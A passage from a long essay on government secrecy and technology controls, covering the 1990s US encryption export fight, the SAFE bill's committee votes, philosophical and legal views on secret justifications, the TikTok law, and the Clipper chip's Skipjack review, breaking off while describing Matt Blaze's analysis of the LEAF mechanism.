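Supporters of looser controls had far more votes three years later. Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) bill in February 1997. It would have ended licensing for most generally available encryption software and barred the government from forcing people to give spare keys to a third party. According to Best, more than 245 of the House's 435 members co-sponsored the bill. Five committees considered it that year, and the version each approved shows how differently legislators responded to the same officials.

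The House Committee on the Judiciary's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1997) recommended the bill in May. An International Relations subcommittee approved it by 14 votes to 1 on 24 June, and the full International Relations Committee held a classified briefing two days later. On 22 July its chairman, Benjamin Gilman, proposed an amendment to let the President block any export that he thought would endanger national security. Members had been able to hear the secret case at the briefing, but they rejected the amendment by 22 votes to 13.

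Of the 14 subcommittee members recorded as supporting the bill before the briefing, 11 voted against Gilman's amendment after it and three voted for it. Those three may not have changed their minds, since a member could want looser controls and still want the President to have an emergency power. Some of the 14 may also have missed the briefing. Even so, the secret case did not turn the bill's supporters on this committee against it. The committee approved the bill by voice vote. A press release from the trade group CCIA, *'SAFE' Encryption Bill Wins Approval of House International Relations Committee* (1997), described the vote as unanimous, but Gilman and two colleagues published a dissent.

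The National Security Committee, which oversees the armed forces, instead voted 45 to 1 on 9 September to replace the bill's export section. Under the new text, the President would set the maximum strength of encryption that firms could export after a single review, and anything stronger would need a licence. The Secretary of Defense would have to agree to licensing decisions, and no court could review them.

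The committee's history of the bill mentions a hearing on 30 July but no classified briefing. Kennedy's statement shows that the NSA briefed at least one member in secret, and Best reports that the committee acted after briefings by the NSA and other agencies. Members also had a public reason for their vote. The House Committee on National Security pointed out that a company could have loaded widely available encryption software onto a supercomputer and then required the government to let it export the machine. The House had voted 332 to 88 in June to tighten controls on such computers.

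The lopsided vote also did not reflect some members' doubts. Jane Harman, a California Democrat, voted for the amendment but wrote that controls imposed by one country alone would not work. She objected to giving the Defense Department what amounted to a veto, because she had seen no evidence that the existing system for raising security concerns was broken. Loretta Sanchez, another California Democrat, did not vote but said she would have opposed the amendment because strong encryption was already available abroad.

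Two days later the Intelligence Committee went further than the administration had proposed. Its version made it a crime to sell any encryption product in the United States after January 2000 unless authorised people could get immediate access to the unscrambled text. *House Report 105-108* records that NSA, Commerce Department and Justice Department officials had briefed the committee on 6 May, though it does not call the briefing classified. Freeh had publicly asked the Senate for similar domestic requirements on 3 September, so members could have got the idea without a secret briefing. The committee's staff also heard from IBM, Netscape and other companies.

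The Intelligence Committee's bill would also have made later decisions harder to challenge. It barred courts from reviewing export decisions and let the President explain waivers to Congress in a classified report. The Attorney General would have kept a classified record of cases in which encryption had hindered law enforcement. Any member of Congress could have seen this record on request, but the companies bound by the law could not.

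On 24 September the Commerce Committee voted 44 to 6 for a version that eased export controls and created a centre to help the police deal with encryption. The House Committee on Commerce's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1997) argued that the existing controls harmed American manufacturers without adequately helping law enforcement. Crowell had introduced members to encryption at a hearing on 4 September. The committee's list of hearings includes no classified briefing, though individual members may have had one.

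| House committee in 1997 | Briefing before the vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Judiciary | Unclear | Recommended looser controls |
| International Relations | Classified briefing for the full committee | Rejected a presidential security power, 22 to 13, and recommended looser controls |
| National Security | Classified NSA briefing for at least one member | Kept controls, 45 to 1 |
| Intelligence | Agency briefing, possibly classified | Kept controls and added domestic requirements by voice vote |
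| Commerce | No classified briefing on its list of hearings | Recommended looser controls, 44 to 6 |

The five committees' votes followed their responsibilities much more closely than their access to secrets. National Security and Intelligence oversee the agencies that stood to lose from the bill, while Commerce is responsible for promoting exports. International Relations had the best-documented classified briefing of the five, yet it sided with Judiciary and Commerce rather than National Security, which suggests that such briefings did not reliably persuade legislators.

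Five committees are also too few to separate the effect of a briefing from the effects of other differences between them. Legislators often seek seats on committees that suit their districts and opinions, so many National Security members probably leaned towards the Pentagon's view before any official spoke to them. Agencies may also focus their lobbying on the committees most likely to help. In 1999 Hamre thanked the same committee for stopping a "steamroller", and Barbara McNamara, by then the NSA's deputy director, asked it to stop the SAFE bill again.

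Votes also don't reliably show whether members believed what officials told them. A legislator could accept the NSA's whole case and still support the bill, believing that foreign ciphers would cause the same loss of intelligence anyway. Another could doubt the case but vote for controls because of the supercomputers. Kennedy's statement is the clearest sign that a briefing changed a vote, though he may have found it convenient to give a reason that nobody could examine.

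### The National Research Council's report

In November 1993, seven months after the Clipper announcement, Congress called for a comprehensive study of cryptography policy and its effects on national security, law enforcement, business and privacy. The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies, appointed a committee of 16 outsiders. Thirteen of them obtained clearance and looked at the classified material. In May 1996, the committee published its findings, including on whether the public needed that material.

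The National Academies' *Executive Summary* of the study said that people on the government's side and elsewhere had complicated the debate by invoking classified information they could not share. The 13 members with security clearances concluded that the debate could proceed reasonably without it. They thought people did not need secret material to understand why the policy had taken its present form, or to work out in general terms how technology would develop and how policy should respond.

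Much of the committee's own analysis shows why this is plausible. The committee argued from publicly known facts that widespread private use of cryptography was inevitable in the long run: encryption protects banks and telephone networks, criminals and foreign governments can use it too, and people outside government had the expertise to write good ciphers. Someone who knew exactly which foreign messages the NSA could read could better estimate how much intelligence would be lost, but would still have to weigh that loss against the benefits to everyone else.

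In July 1997, Attorney General Janet Reno and other law enforcement chiefs sent Congress an unclassified letter with examples of criminals using encryption. One was a terrorist who had plotted to blow up 11 American airliners and kept encrypted files about the plot on a laptop that police seized in Manila. Opponents could question this example by asking, for instance, whether investigators had failed to read the files, a detail missing from the letter.

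The committee also preferred open debate for a political reason. It recommended that the executive and Congress develop policy together through public discussion, because it believed only this could produce a consensus broad enough for the policy to succeed. It expected such a consensus to increase public trust and help companies plan. The National Research Council said a major difficulty in the debate was that the government had not fully explained why it rejected some alternatives.

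The committee still accepted the security agencies' argument that ending all controls at once would be unreasonable. It recommended relaxing them gradually, starting by making it easy to export products that used the 56-bit federal standard cipher, and keeping some restrictions to give the agencies time to adapt. The International Relations Committee later quoted the study in support of the SAFE bill, which would have removed controls much faster than the study recommended.

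Defenders of secrecy could reply that many decisions are about particular cases, and the committee itself agreed that classified details are often important in those. Suppose a company wants to sell an encryption system to a foreign telephone operator. A general debate about cryptography would not tell officials whether to grant the licence, because the answer may depend on whether the NSA is listening to that operator's network. Officials cannot discuss this in public without ending the operation.

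The limit on key length is harder to classify, because it applies to every exporter but the amount of intelligence lost at a given limit depends on what the NSA can break. The committee avoided this difficulty by choosing 56 bits because that strength met most commercial needs, which anyone could check. Even so, the cleared members' conclusion is more convincing about the direction of policy than about the exact limit.

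### Why the controls fell

Congress never passed the SAFE bill. The House Rules Committee, which decides how bills reach the floor, took no action on the conflicting versions in 1997 or 1998. Goodlatte tried again in 1999 with 257 co-sponsors, and the committees split the same way. The administration then removed most of the restrictions itself, announcing the change in September 1999 and issuing the rules in January 2000.

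Secrecy alone cannot explain why the controls fell when they did, because the NSA's capabilities were about as secret in 1999 as they had been in 1993. But people may not support a burdensome rule indefinitely when officials refuse to justify it, so secrecy could have left the controls with few defenders as several other pressures grew over those years.

American encryption companies faced foreign competition. The Congressional Research Service cites a 1997 survey that found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries, and a 1999 study that found more than 800 from 35 countries, at least 167 of which offered strong encryption. In 1998 an American company, Network Associates, had a Swiss firm rebuild its 128-bit program from a published book, because the export rules covered the software but not the book. Customers abroad could then buy a product that the company could not legally have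 sent them from the United States. In July 1998 a civil liberties group broke a 56-bit key with equipment costing less than $250,000, which made the strength that officials were willing to let companies export look inadequate.

The government disputed how much the foreign products mattered. The House of Representatives published the Intelligence Committee's finding that few people used them and that American firms held at least 75% of the world market. The dissenters on the International Relations Committee wrote that the administration accepted that foreign products existed, but thought the people and governments threatening American security did not yet use them widely. Secrecy probably hurt the government's case somewhat, because the NSA was better placed than anyone to know what its targets were using but could not publish a list. Exporters could count products in a catalogue, while officials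 had to ask the public to trust their claims about use. But the evidence might not have saved the controls, since it would have shown only that the targets had not switched yet.

Companies also became better organised. In March 1998 more than 100 firms and other groups, including Microsoft, America Online and the National Rifle Association, formed a coalition to lobby against the controls. The Economic Strategy Institute, an industry-minded think tank, estimated that existing policy would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. Such forecasts came from interested parties, but they gave legislators a specific cost to weigh against a benefit that officials could describe only in general terms. Electronic commerce strengthened the argument, because shoppers would not send credit card numbers over the internet unless they thought it was safe. By the summer of 1998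 the Republican leaders of both chambers favoured looser rules.

Court challenges added to the pressure. In May 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had sued for the right to publish encryption code. The administration announced its change of policy four months later. The timing makes it likely that the ruling had some influence, but it cannot show how much, because many other pressures had built up by then.

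Secret briefings may have prolonged the controls. Hamre believed that the National Security Committee had saved the controls in 1997, and a bill that a majority of the House supported never reached a vote. Other possible explanations include police opposition and the difficulty of reconciling five versions of the bill. But if the briefings helped win over the two committees that rewrote it, secrecy helped the policy survive in Congress for two years, though it left outsiders unconvinced.

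People at the time talked about trust, but seldom about whether the secret evidence was true. Clipper's critics did not trust the government with their keys. The House Committee on International Relations predicted that nobody would buy a product whose key the US government could obtain. It also dismissed as speculation the hope that other countries would adopt the American approach. Hamre told the House Committee on Armed Services that many members of Congress feared the administration wanted to force key recovery on everyone. Only the National Research Council's committee directly connected open discussion with public trust, in a 1996 recommendation made well before the controls fell.

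Secrecy more likely weakened the government's defence of the export controls than caused their collapse. The case that secrecy brought them down rests on complaints that were mostly about other things. In January 2001, the Congressional Research Service wrote that opposition had grown as industry and privacy groups lobbied Congress and a consensus formed that electronic commerce needed encryption. It also noted that the new policy seemed to satisfy industry, while privacy groups still worried about surveillance. This is what one would expect if commercial pressure was the main reason the controls ended.

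The administration preserved some secrecy when it relaxed the controls. It kept the technical review of exports, which McNamara had told Congress gave the NSA valuable insight into what firms were selling and to whom. The same month it announced the relaxation, it also sent Congress a draft law that would have let investigators withhold their decryption techniques from open court.

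## Whether a rule can be legitimate when its reasons are secret

For most of the 1990s, American software exporters had to follow rules without being told the full justification for them. Even if the NSA was right about strong ciphers, an exporter could fairly ask whether a government may bind people for reasons it will not give them. Philosophers have argued about this since at least the eighteenth century. Courts usually face the narrower question of who may read the secret evidence before a judge rules.

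### Kant's publicity test

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political conduct. An action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. One of his examples is a large state that plans to absorb a small one because the small one cuts its territory in two. If the large state announced this principle, small states would unite against it and rival powers would compete to take the small state, so the plan can work only in secret. Kant took this need for secrecy as a sign that the plan was illegitimate.

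The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that Kant's publicity test applies to the maxim and not to each action, so a government may hide a particular act if it could openly defend the policy behind it. Passing the test doesn't prove that a policy is just, since, as Kant noted, a state with overwhelming power has no need to conceal its plans.

The main difficulty is deciding how specifically to state the maxim. Suppose the police plan to raid a local mafia on a certain day. If they had to publish a maxim that included the date, the mafiosi would hide and the raid would fail, but that hardly makes the raid unjust. The police could instead publish a more general maxim, that they may choose when to carry out raids without giving notice, and the raid could still succeed. But almost any policy could be published without defeating its purpose if it were worded generally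 enough.

For encryption controls, the government could safely have published the principle that it may refuse to export ciphers its codebreakers could not break, and may decline to say which ones those are. Clinton's 1996 order came close to stating this principle. But the government could not have published the statement "we refuse cipher C because we cannot read it". If a rule is legitimate only when its reasons can be published, the same refusal therefore passes or fails depending on how officials describe it.

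The philosopher David Luban suggested repairing the test by asking why publicity would defeat the policy. On his view, a policy's need for secrecy counts against it only if the people who would frustrate it have at least partly justifiable moral grounds. A foreign army that switched to cipher C would be protecting its plans, so its switch would not show whether the export rule was fair. But suppose officials had limited exports because they expected firms to sell one weak product everywhere, which would leave Americans with weak encryption too. American customers who learned of this would have had a good reason to resist. Whether the controls pass Luban's version of the test depends on what officials were trying to do. An honest official can apply it, but it gives little help to outsiders such as exporters, who could not find out what the officials' aims were.

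Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, rejected the idea behind the test. He held that secrecy can make an action right that would otherwise be wrong. Lying, for instance, might sometimes do more good than harm, but if everyone accepted this, the general feeling against lying would weaken. He concluded that people who believe secrecy can justify an action should keep that belief fairly secret too. A government that followed his advice could be acting for the best, but its citizens would have no reason to believe its account of when it keeps secrets, because it could justify misleading them about that in the same way.

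### A public decision to keep a secret

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that citizens can hold officials to account only for policies they know about, but that some policies stop working once the public knows about them ("Democratic Secrecy," 1999, quoted at length in Chinen's *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, 2009). One way out is to hide a policy for a time and publish it later. Because officials could abuse that permission, Thompson required "second-order publicity", which means that citizens and their representatives can openly debate whether the secrecy is justified, even though they don't know the secret.

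Congress could have held this kind of debate about encryption without learning anything about the NSA's abilities. Members could have decided in public which facts officials may withhold from a licence applicant, for how long, and who should review a refusal. Clinton's order met only part of Thompson's condition. Clinton announced that the facts about foreign products would stay secret and explained why, but his order left exporters with almost no way to contest the decision.

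Thompson admitted that his solution has limits. Sometimes the disputed part of a policy is specific to one case, cannot be revealed without ruining the policy, and has effects that nobody can reverse. Some policies would fail even if people discussed them only in general terms. He saw two options for these cases: relying on trusted representatives to review the policy in private, or holding a very general debate. He conceded that neither usually provides enough accountability.

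Mokrosinska (2022) argues in *Necessary but Illegitimate* that necessity cannot make government secrecy legitimate. In her view, political authority requires principles that people can state in advance and that limit what officials may do. Nobody can write such a principle for necessity, because emergencies are by nature unforeseen. If a legislature lists the circumstances that justify secrecy, a government can always say that a new crisis requires it to go beyond the list. A public agreement to allow "necessary" secrets therefore leaves the government to decide what is necessary. Her example is the British government's refusal to release the minutes of March 2003 Cabinet meetings about Iraq. The government used a veto meant for exceptional cases, and the Information Commissioner complained that the most important Cabinet discussions would always count as exceptional.

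In her view, a necessary secret can at best be "vindicated", meaning that the community later does not, on balance, regret it. That judgment comes too late to help an exporter who has already lost a contract. But her argument concerns secrecy that officials justify by necessity, and she doesn't deny that secrecy can be legitimate on other grounds. Her earlier article, *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), defends Thompson by arguing that when a legislature defines the public's right to government information, it also defines what falls outside that right. Because a technology control that runs for decades is not an emergency, legislators have time to specify what officials may withhold, set a date when the secrecy ends and have someone else check each refusal.

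Chinen also suggests questions for public debate about secrecy, including whether people already know about the method officials want to protect, whether a target could easily evade it, and how much the intelligence affects policy. A target can easily change its codes, for example, but a country can't easily hide a large movement of troops from satellites. Chinen argues that citizens should heavily discount a claim of secrecy when officials cannot answer such questions satisfactorily. The NSA would have had a good answer to the question about evasion, but probably a weaker one on whether export rules still kept strong ciphers from its targets.

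### Secrets that nobody suspects

Thompson's debate can begin only if people know there is something to debate. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, builds a theory on this point, using a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele had drawn for private disputes. Photographs of detainees are a shallow secret if the public knows an agency is withholding them, and a deep secret if outsiders have no idea they exist. Most secrets lie in between, depending on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

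The encryption controls rested largely on shallow secrets, which outsiders know exist even though they don't know the contents. Exporters knew that the NSA had a view of their products and was not explaining it, so they could lobby, commission surveys and testify. An AI developer that blacks out a passage in a published test summary is also keeping a shallow secret. If the developer never mentions a worrying test at all, the secret is deep, and nobody outside can ask about the test because they don't know it happened.

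Pozen accepts many of the usual arguments for secrecy but thinks they seldom justify deep secrecy, in which even the existence of the secret is hidden. Officials may speak more frankly in private, for example, but US Supreme Court justices do so even though everyone knows they meet behind closed doors. Deep secrecy also weakens the argument from consent. Citizens can reasonably vote for a system that will keep some facts from them if they can judge the results later. Pozen doubts that they can meaningfully consent to actions they will never be able to suspect, and compares such consent to voting to give up the right to vote.

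Some policies, though, fail as soon as outsiders learn of them. Pozen considers a CIA plot to kill a foreign leader, and a disease agency that has found a new virus and fears causing panic before it knows how dangerous the virus is. Codebreaking often depends on secrecy too.

He answers that people who defend deep secrecy assume the secret's keepers should also decide what counts as a good outcome. The disease agency knows more than anyone about viruses, but it has no special skill in weighing a possible panic against people's chance to protect themselves. It can also make the secret shallower without telling the public, by informing the White House, Congress or lawyers in another department. An intelligence agency could do the same, and how much this helps depends on how well the newly informed officials do their job.

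### Who checks the overseers

Sagar (2013), in *Secrets and Leaks*, doubts that lawmakers and judges can oversee secrecy well, because they lack both the relevant information and the ability to tell how much harm disclosure would cause. Giving a small group of legislators full access doesn't solve the problem. As the Claremont Review of Books reports his argument, those legislators will attract suspicion too, because the public cannot see how they conduct their oversight. Someone who distrusts the NSA has no better way to check a committee that vouches for it.

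Sagar concludes that the most credible check is individuals who disclose secrets without permission. According to New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2013), he prefers whistleblowers who act publicly to anonymous leakers, and worries that too many leaks produce a paranoid political culture. But whistleblowers are also unchecked. They are unelected, usually break the law, and choose which documents the public will see. An official with a grudge could release only the memo that makes a sound control look baseless.

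A defender of Sagar could reply that anyone can examine a published document, whereas people have to take a committee's assurance on trust. This reply is strongest when the document shows misconduct, and weak when the evidence for a technology control is dangerous to publish. Someone who leaked a plan for a cyberattack to prove that the danger was real would also be giving the plan to attackers.

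Sagar's argument may also demand too much of oversight, because citizens can learn from overseers they cannot verify. In the earlier worked example, a reviewer who confirmed one false claim in five still raised a listener's belief from 44% to about 78%. The listener needed only some reason to think that the reviewer did not share the agency's mistakes, which is the reason for appointing independent experts. Courts offer another source of independence, because a judge normally hears from someone who wants the government to lose.

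### The accident report in Reynolds

In October 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia during a flight to test secret electronic equipment, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian observers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, saying disclosure would harm national security. It would not show the report even to the trial judge in private, so he ruled for the widows.

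The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the leading case on what Americans call the state secrets privilege. It held that a judge must decide whether the privilege applies without forcing the government to disclose what it is trying to protect. If the circumstances show a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets, the judge should not insist on reading it, even alone. The judge should examine the government's claim more closely when a party has a greater need for the evidence. The government had offered to let the widows question the surviving crew, so the Court thought they could manage without the report. It ruled without reading the report, and the widows settled for less than the trial judge had awarded.

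The Air Force later declassified the report, and in 2000 the daughter of one of the dead observers obtained a copy. It contained no details of the secret equipment, but it recorded that the Air Force had not made changes to the aircraft that its own technical orders required to reduce the risk of fire. The widows had needed this kind of evidence. The families asked the courts to reopen the case, but in 2005 a federal appeals court found that they had not proved fraud. It accepted that the government's original statements could have referred to sensitive information about the aircraft and its mission rather than to the equipment.

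In principle, *Reynolds* comes close to what Thompson wanted, because the privilege is a public rule and a judge reviews each use of it. But a judge who doesn't open the file can check only whether the claim sounds plausible, and it was plausible that a report about a secret flight would contain secrets. According to Eric Posner's review in the New Republic, Sagar approves of judicial deference, and judges often say they lack the training to second-guess soldiers and spies. The accident report fits that view poorly, because a judge would have needed no military training to see that it did not describe the equipment.

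### Reading the file without the other side

When the government successfully claims the state secrets privilege under *Reynolds*, the court excludes the evidence, so the government cannot use it either. In other disputes, the government wants a judge to rely on evidence that its opponent never sees. The judge at least reads it but, like the legislators at the encryption briefings, hears nobody challenge it.

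Britain tried to give people some defence against secret evidence by introducing special advocates in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security. A special advocate is a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret evidence and argues, in the closed part of the hearing, for the person excluded from it. After reading the evidence, however, the advocate generally may not speak to that person about the case without permission. If the evidence is a report that the person met a terrorist in Leeds on 4 May, the advocate can question whether the source is reliable but can't ask the person where they were that day.

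In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of foreign nationals whom Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists. The Court accepted that the government could keep some evidence secret and that special advocates helped. But it held that an advocate can do little for a detainee who doesn't know enough about the allegations to give useful instructions. The government must therefore give the detainee a summary of the allegations, which British lawyers call a gist.

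The Court's treatment of individual detainees shows how much a gist of secret evidence must contain. Some knew that officials accused them of buying particular equipment or of meeting named suspects at stated times and places, and the Court thought that they could answer those allegations. Officials accused two others of raising money for terrorists. One had seen evidence of large sums passing through his bank account, and the other had seen evidence that he had raised money through fraud. But the evidence connecting the money to terrorism remained secret, so neither man could challenge that connection, and the Court found that Britain had violated their rights. It reached the same result for two men who had been told little more than that officials accused them of belonging to extremist groups.

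Later in 2009 the House of Lords applied this rule to control orders, which restricted where suspects could live and whom they could meet. In some cases the government then revoked an order rather than disclose more of its evidence. Requiring the government to disclose the gist of its evidence can therefore end a control that the secret evidence would have justified. Officials must also decide whether keeping the control matters more to them than keeping the secret, which they otherwise never have to do.

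The requirement to provide a gist, or summary, of the secret evidence may not extend to most technology controls. In *Home Office v. Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance was not automatically entitled to a gist in an employment claim, partly because his liberty was not at stake. By that standard, a software company refused an export licence has an even weaker claim. A gist could also be hard to write. If an exporter were told that a foreign telephone company would use its product to carry military calls, it could reply that the telephone company already had a Swiss alternative, but the gist would also suggest whose calls the NSA was listening to.

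### Bernstein and Karn

American courts considered the encryption controls in two cases that ended very differently. In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export a textbook on cryptography and a disk containing source code printed in the book. The department allowed the book and refused the disk. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish a cipher he had written and discuss it with other mathematicians. Both men argued that the First Amendment protected source code as speech. The government relied on declarations from security officials, who described in general terms how the spread of encryption products could harm intelligence gathering.

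The judge in *Karn v. Department of State* dismissed the case in March 1996. Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items the executive put on the Munitions List. On the free-speech claim, the judge assumed that the code might be protected but would not second-guess the executive's view that exporting such products would harm national security. Karn therefore could not win by pointing out that anyone abroad could type in the code from the book.

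In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held, two to one, that the rules were an unlawful system of advance censorship as they applied to Bernstein's source code. Officials could refuse a licence on vague national security grounds, applications that went to the President had no deadline, and an applicant could not get meaningful review in court. The panel could find these faults in the published rules, without deciding whether the officials were right about the danger. This is close to Thompson's approach, under which the government may have secrets but must submit its decisions to a fair procedure.

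In September 1999 the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case, which withdrew the panel's decision. The administration relaxed the rules in January 2000, before any rehearing. Karn had lost and Bernstein had won only briefly, but the new policy gave both most of what they wanted.

### TikTok

Congress acted against TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users, after hearing secret evidence about its Chinese owner, ByteDance. Officials feared that the Chinese government could make ByteDance hand over American users' data or change what those users saw on the app. On 7 March 2024 the House Energy and Commerce Committee heard classified testimony and voted 50 to 0 for a bill to force ByteDance to sell TikTok. All House members could attend a classified briefing on 12 March, and the House passed the bill by 352 to 65 the next day.

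The secret case did not persuade everyone who heard it. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who voted against the bill, said nothing in the briefing was unique to TikTok. After a briefing for senators, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Marsha Blackburn, who both took the threat seriously, asked the administration to declassify information so the public could understand it. In April, President Biden signed a revised version of the bill, which barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold the app.

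TikTok sued, and in July 2024 the Justice Department filed statements by intelligence and law enforcement officials with long passages blacked out. It wanted the judges to read the full versions without showing them to TikTok's lawyers. TikTok objected that it could not answer evidence it had not seen. In the public filings, the government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, and its case was mainly about what China could do.

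The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the TikTok law on 6 December 2024, and the Supreme Court did so unanimously on 17 January 2025. Both courts said they had relied on the public record. The Supreme Court based its decision mostly on the risk from data collection, which the government could explain without secret evidence because everyone agreed that TikTok gathered a great deal of data. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased the Court had not considered the classified material. He wrote that secret evidence in court raised "obvious constitutional concerns" because a party should normally have the chance to show that the evidence against it is untrue.

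The secret evidence may still have influenced the result indirectly. Both courts gave considerable weight to the judgement of Congress and the executive about a future threat, which was based partly on classified information. Although TikTok did not have to answer that information in court, it had to overcome the judges' deference to people who had read it. It is hard to see how a litigant could do that without knowing what had persuaded those people.

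The government then did not enforce the law for a year. TikTok briefly shut down in the United States on the night of 18 January. On 20 January President Donald Trump, who had tried to ban the app in 2020, ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days. His order said that his administration had to review the sensitive intelligence about TikTok, so a new president could treat the secret case that had persuaded Congress as still open to review. He extended the delay repeatedly. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the American business, with Oracle and two investment firms as its leading investors. ByteDance kept just under 20%.

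The law eventually led to a change of ownership, and it has not been repealed. But the change came about a year after the nine-month deadline Congress had set, which suggests that the threat was less urgent than Congress had thought. Public support for a ban had also fallen, from 50% of American adults in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024, after Congress had passed the law, according to Pew Research Center polls. We can't tell from the polls whether secrecy caused the drop, since many people simply liked the app, but a president who ignored the deadline had little reason to fear voters.

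### AI companies and the limits of winning in court

The United States has begun to use similar powers against AI companies. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put the Chinese developer Zhipu on a list of firms that need a licence to receive American technology. It said Zhipu was helping to modernise China's military but did not publish the evidence, and the company replied that the decision had no factual basis. In the terms of *A and Others*, Zhipu had received the allegation but very little of the gist of the evidence behind it.

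A company that cannot examine the security evidence against it may still be able to challenge the government's motive, if officials have discussed it publicly. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, the Defense Department labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. One of the laws involved lets the government show classified parts of its record to the judges alone. In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked an action the department had taken under another law, largely because of officials' public statements. She found that they had probably been punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the company's challenge.

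Even a company that clearly wins a challenge to secret evidence may remain subject to the control. In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought wind-farm projects near a US Navy training area in Oregon, and President Barack Obama ordered it to sell them on security grounds. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government had violated the company's rights by not letting it see and respond to the unclassified evidence, though Ralls had no right to see the classified evidence. The ruling left Obama's order in place, and Ralls settled with the government the following year and agreed to sell the projects.

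## Independent reviewers who are shown the evidence

A cleared reviewer is an outsider who, with an authority's permission, examines secret evidence and reports a judgement on it to people who can't see it. Thirteen members of the National Research Council's committee did this in 1996. The public gains only if the reviewer is more likely than the authority to notice that a claim is false and to say so.

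Whether outsiders can trust the reviewers' conclusions depends largely on the terms of the review. An agency that picks its own reviewers can pick people who already agree with it. Reviewers who can read only what the agency hands them may never learn what it left out, and reviewers with little time may have to rely on the agency's analysis. If reviewers need permission to publish, or must all sign one report, outsiders may not learn that one of them had doubts. Reviewers also find it harder to disagree with an agency if they need its goodwill for a clearance, a contract or the next set of files.

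### Five experts and a secret cipher

When the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993, critics suspected that its classified cipher, Skipjack, contained a hidden weakness that would let the government listen in without the escrowed keys. The NSA had designed the cipher, so the White House promised to show the details to "respected experts from outside the government", who would report publicly on what they found.

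Gomes (1993), in *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe*, reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, invited 11 experts. They had to obtain a security clearance and agree to discuss their findings without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined. Of the five who accepted, Ernest Brickell worked at the government-funded Sandia National Laboratories, and David Maher worked at AT&T, which was building a telephone device around the Clipper chip. The others were Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, who later defended Clipper before Congress, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications and Walter Tuchman of Amperif.

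In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) describe their review of the Skipjack cipher. They spent three days in June at a research centre, where the cipher's designer explained each feature and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described its attempts to break the cipher. Denning then ran statistical tests on a supercomputer at the NSA, with the agency's staff helping to program them, while Kent compared Skipjack with ciphers that protected classified information. The five reviewers met again in July and published their report on 28 July, 37 days after their first meeting. They acknowledged that a full evaluation would have taken many years of work, so they concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher and added several tests of their own.

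They first concluded that, if the price of computing power halved every 18 months, it would take 36 years before breaking Skipjack by trying every key cost as little as breaking DES, the federal standard cipher, did in 1993. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer than DES's 56-bit keys, so there were about 16.8 million times as many to try, and the price would have to halve 24 times to make up the difference. Anyone could check this calculation, because the key length was public.

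The panel also found no significant risk that an attacker could break Skipjack by a shortcut. Readers had to take this second conclusion on trust, and it depended heavily on the NSA's account of its own work. The agency had told the panel that dozens of its evaluators had tried to break the cipher, many of them for at least a year.

The panel concluded that Skipjack would protect calls just as well if its design became public. The government had other reasons for keeping the design secret. Outsiders who knew it could build devices that worked with Clipper telephones but gave investigators no access, and they might learn techniques the NSA used in ciphers for classified information.

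The government had wanted the panel to reassure buyers. *NIST Explains Clipper "Review"* (Sobel, 1993) quotes a letter in which NIST said it had convened the experts to "encourage widespread acceptance" of the cipher in the marketplace, not to obtain advice. On that basis, NIST considered the panel exempt from the law that opens advisory committees to public scrutiny. It also said that any records prepared for the experts would be at the NSA. Sobel was a lawyer for Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which opposed Clipper, but the quoted words are NIST's. They suggest that the government would have had little use for an unfavourable report, though they don't show that the five experts were insincere.

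According to Gomes, NIST had asked the five experts for individual findings, but at their first meeting they decided to combine their evaluations into a joint report. With separate findings, readers could have seen whether some of the experts were less confident than others.

### The flaw that Matt Blaze found

Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a rival encryption system, complained in 1993 that the reviewers would see only part of Clipper. "There are a million other places where you can do some funny business," he told Gomes. The panel partly agreed and extended its review beyond the cipher to the rest of the system. NSA staff briefed it on the mechanism that gave investigators access to calls. But parts of the system were still being designed, so the panel judged only the cipher and left the rest for a final report.

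Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in that access mechanism the following year. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that NSA staff gave him a sample of a related product, a computer card called Tessera, and asked him to look for interesting uses. He asked whether he could publish his results, and to his surprise they agreed.

At the start of each conversation, a Clipper device sent a Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), a 128-bit block containing the device's 32-bit serial number, the conversation's 80-bit key in encrypted form, and a 16-bit checksum for detecting errors or tampering. Investigators could use the serial number to request the device's escrowed key, then recover the conversation's key and listen. To stop people from leaving out the LEAF, the receiving device would not decrypt anything until it received a valid one.

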